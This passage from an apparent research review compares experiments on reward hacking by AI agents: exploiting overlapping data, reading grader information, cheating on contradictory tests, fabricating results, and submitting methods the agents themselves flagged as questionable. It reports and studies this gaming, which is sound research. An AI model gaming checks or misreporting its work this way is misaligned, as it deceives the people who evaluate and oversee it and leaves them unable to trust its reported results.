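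The 57.1% figure depends on a broad definition of hacking. The judges' instructions count ordinary optimisation as hacking if it produces a program with a large gap between its public and hidden scores, whether or not the agent meant to exploit anything. Looking up a source's past values is a standard method when the same sources will appear again. The basic prompt didn't mention that the hidden data came from new sources, and a sample log in the agents' instructions lists a similar method as a routine experiment, so some of these agents may have solved the problem as they understood it.

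Agents also did not need the visible score to discover the exploit in the two tasks with overlapping data. Each source or group of duplicates in those tasks has four rows in the training set, so an agent could hold back some of those rows and discover that the lookup works without running the evaluator. Only the random-answer task requires information about the public answers, either from the score or from the file that contains them, and it had by far the lowest exploit rate. However, the judges applied a narrower standard to that task, counting an agent's use of forbidden answers during its experiments only if the exploit carried over into the final program.

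Prasad and colleagues also found that agents tended to keep more of their experiments in hacking runs. When a hacking run was compared with a non-hacking run by the same model under the same conditions, the agent had kept more in the hacking run about three-quarters of the time. This could mean that following the score step by step leads an agent to the shortcut, or equally that the shortcut, once found, produces more improvements to keep.

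### Telling agents that shortcuts don't count

Half of the runs included a validity rule, under which a better score did not count as success if it depended on leaked information, duplicated data, overlapping sources or another shortcut. The agent was supposed to discard any such experiment and report the problem. The hacking rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it, a reduction of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.5).

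Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, and the other five agents showed no clear change. The rule names the shortcuts that the tasks contain, so an agent that had read it could hardly think that overlapping sources were fair to use. The 54.0% is therefore better evidence of misconduct than the overall 57.1%.

In a further test, four of the agents had to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure and explain the label in one line. Among runs that recorded at least one experiment, 56.3% of those with labels ended in hacking, compared with 55.6% of those without.

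The agents' descriptions show why such rules may work less well than hoped. Both judges agreed that 681 runs involved hacking, and another model classified what the agents wrote in those runs.

| What the agent wrote | Share of 681 hacking runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
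| Showed no awareness of a problem | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

Prasad and colleagues write that agents name the shortcut or question the method in a large majority of hacking runs, but these two categories add up to 59.3%. The total reaches 92.4% only when it includes general remarks about overfitting, which careful analysts also make about honest models. An agent that names the overlap and calls its method a success may also consider the method legitimate.

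The validity rule changed these descriptions more than it changed behaviour. Among matched runs that ended in hacking with and without the rule, the share in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, while the share in which it questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. So about a quarter of these agents, when shown the rule, acknowledged that their method was questionable and submitted it anyway. Similarly, Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 often calculated the right choice in bandit games and then made a different one.

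### Retries while the exploit stays open

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini come closer to measuring the effect of feedback. They altered coding tests to contradict the written task, so a program could pass only by cheating. Cheating was possible with or without feedback, but in one version of the benchmark, allowing several submissions with feedback after each failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

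Most of the cheating occurred without the retries. The extra 5 points come from both the feedback and the additional attempts, so the feedback alone could have a smaller effect. An average over models can also hide large differences between them, as it did for the validity rule.

Letting agents stop and flag the task for a human had a much larger effect for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the checklist setup, then, the pressure may have come more from having to continue than from the score, since an honest answer led only to another request to do better.

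In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) followed agents over longer series of games. They added a simulated file system to text games and hid the solution in it. Three models each played twenty series of ten Wordle games and remembered all their earlier games. The models often started cheating only after several wins and losses, and once they had cheated they almost always did so again, behaviour that Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

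Simpler explanations fit the same pattern. An agent with a constant 15% chance of looking for the file in each game would play the first three games honestly 61% of the time, so a late start doesn't show that losing drove it to cheat. After one success, the agent also knows where the solution is, which makes cheating easier in every later game. Because the agent kept its memory in all cases, the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the exploit from the effect of past results.

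Telling models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that they would be replaced if they failed, had little effect on how often they cheated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even cheated less under the stronger threats. An explicit ban on hacking reduced cheating in all five models tested but did not eliminate it. Harder games led to more cheating in most models. Agents seem more likely to cheat when winning honestly is difficult than when the prompt emphasises the stakes.

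### Open shortcuts without a displayed score

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs such as analysing logs, building data pipelines and speeding up code. Each agent had one attempt and never received the grader's verdict. Its system prompt told it only to complete the task and did not mention evaluation. But the working folder contained unintended help, including information meant for the grader and, in some tasks, a readable checking script.

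The agents exploited such openings in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Agents can therefore hack rewards without seeing a final score, although these agents did have some feedback. They could infer from a checking script what would pass, and the tasks that involved speeding up code reported a measured speed. The seven models with the highest overall rates cheated most in those optimization tasks, but only slightly more than in log analysis. These rates shouldn't be compared with the 57.1% from the prediction problems, because the tasks, the models and the definitions of hacking all differ.

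DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from worked examples after its initial training, exploited an opening in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which starts from the same base model but learned through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task. Thaman considers this strong evidence of an association between training method and exploitation, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive. The more cautious word is appropriate because this is only one pair of models, and all of their training after the base model differed.

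Thaman finds the same direction at other companies, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8% and GPT-4o at 0.9%. The Anthropic comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, so the difference could equally reflect progress in preventing reward hacking. Whatever the cause, the results are a reason not to explain an agent's cheating by its prompt alone, because two models can respond very differently to the same instructions and opportunity.

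When Thaman restricted file access, protected the grading code and checked the steps more strictly, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agent still had one attempt and saw no score, so this is the cleanest estimate of how the opportunity to exploit affects the exploit rate.

The benchmark also provides weak evidence that less feedback could increase exploits. In jobs made of linked steps, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't verify its own work. But longer jobs are also harder, and the sample is small. Each model had five jobs at each length, so the reported average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five is about five jobs out of 65.

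Where models revealed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of their exploits. Agents typically said that reading the grader's information was more efficient than searching the logs, or that making up plausible results was a practical response to limited time. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss many of the remaining 28%. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models that could produce sound-looking mathematics while taking the answer from a hint in the prompt.

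### The comparison that is still missing

Set side by side, the experiments differ in what their agents could see and in what the researchers changed.

| Study | Score information the agent saw | Attempts | Main changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Its reward after each failed attempt | One, or several in one context | Reward, reflection and retries together |
| Pan and colleagues | Comments and ratings on each draft | Five rewrites | History available to author and judge |
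| *ImpossibleBench* | Feedback on failed submissions | One or several | Feedback and retries together |
| Roth and colleagues | Wins and losses | One game, or ten with memory | Difficulty and instructions |
| Prasad and colleagues | The public score, never the hidden one | As many as time allowed | Validity rule |
| Thaman | No verdict, but some readable checks | One | Models, difficulty and access to exploits |

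No published experiment appears to hide the score from some agents while giving all agents the same exploit and the same number of attempts. The results above show that access to an exploit matters a great deal and that retries with feedback can increase cheating, but they do not show how much of that increase comes from reading the score.

The prediction problems would suit such a test. The evaluator could record the public score as usual but tell the agent only that the program had run. Agents could still find the overlapping data and try the lookup on their training rows. The instruction to keep whatever improves the public score would have to change for both groups, because agents can't follow it without seeing the score. If about half of the runs still ended in hacking, showing the score would not be the main cause.

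A reward swap could then test whether agents that have found the shortcut follow the displayed score. The evaluator would report worse scores for programs that use the lookup and better scores for programs that rely on the real pattern. An agent guided by the displayed score should abandon the shortcut, while one that had decided from the data alone that the lookup works might keep it.
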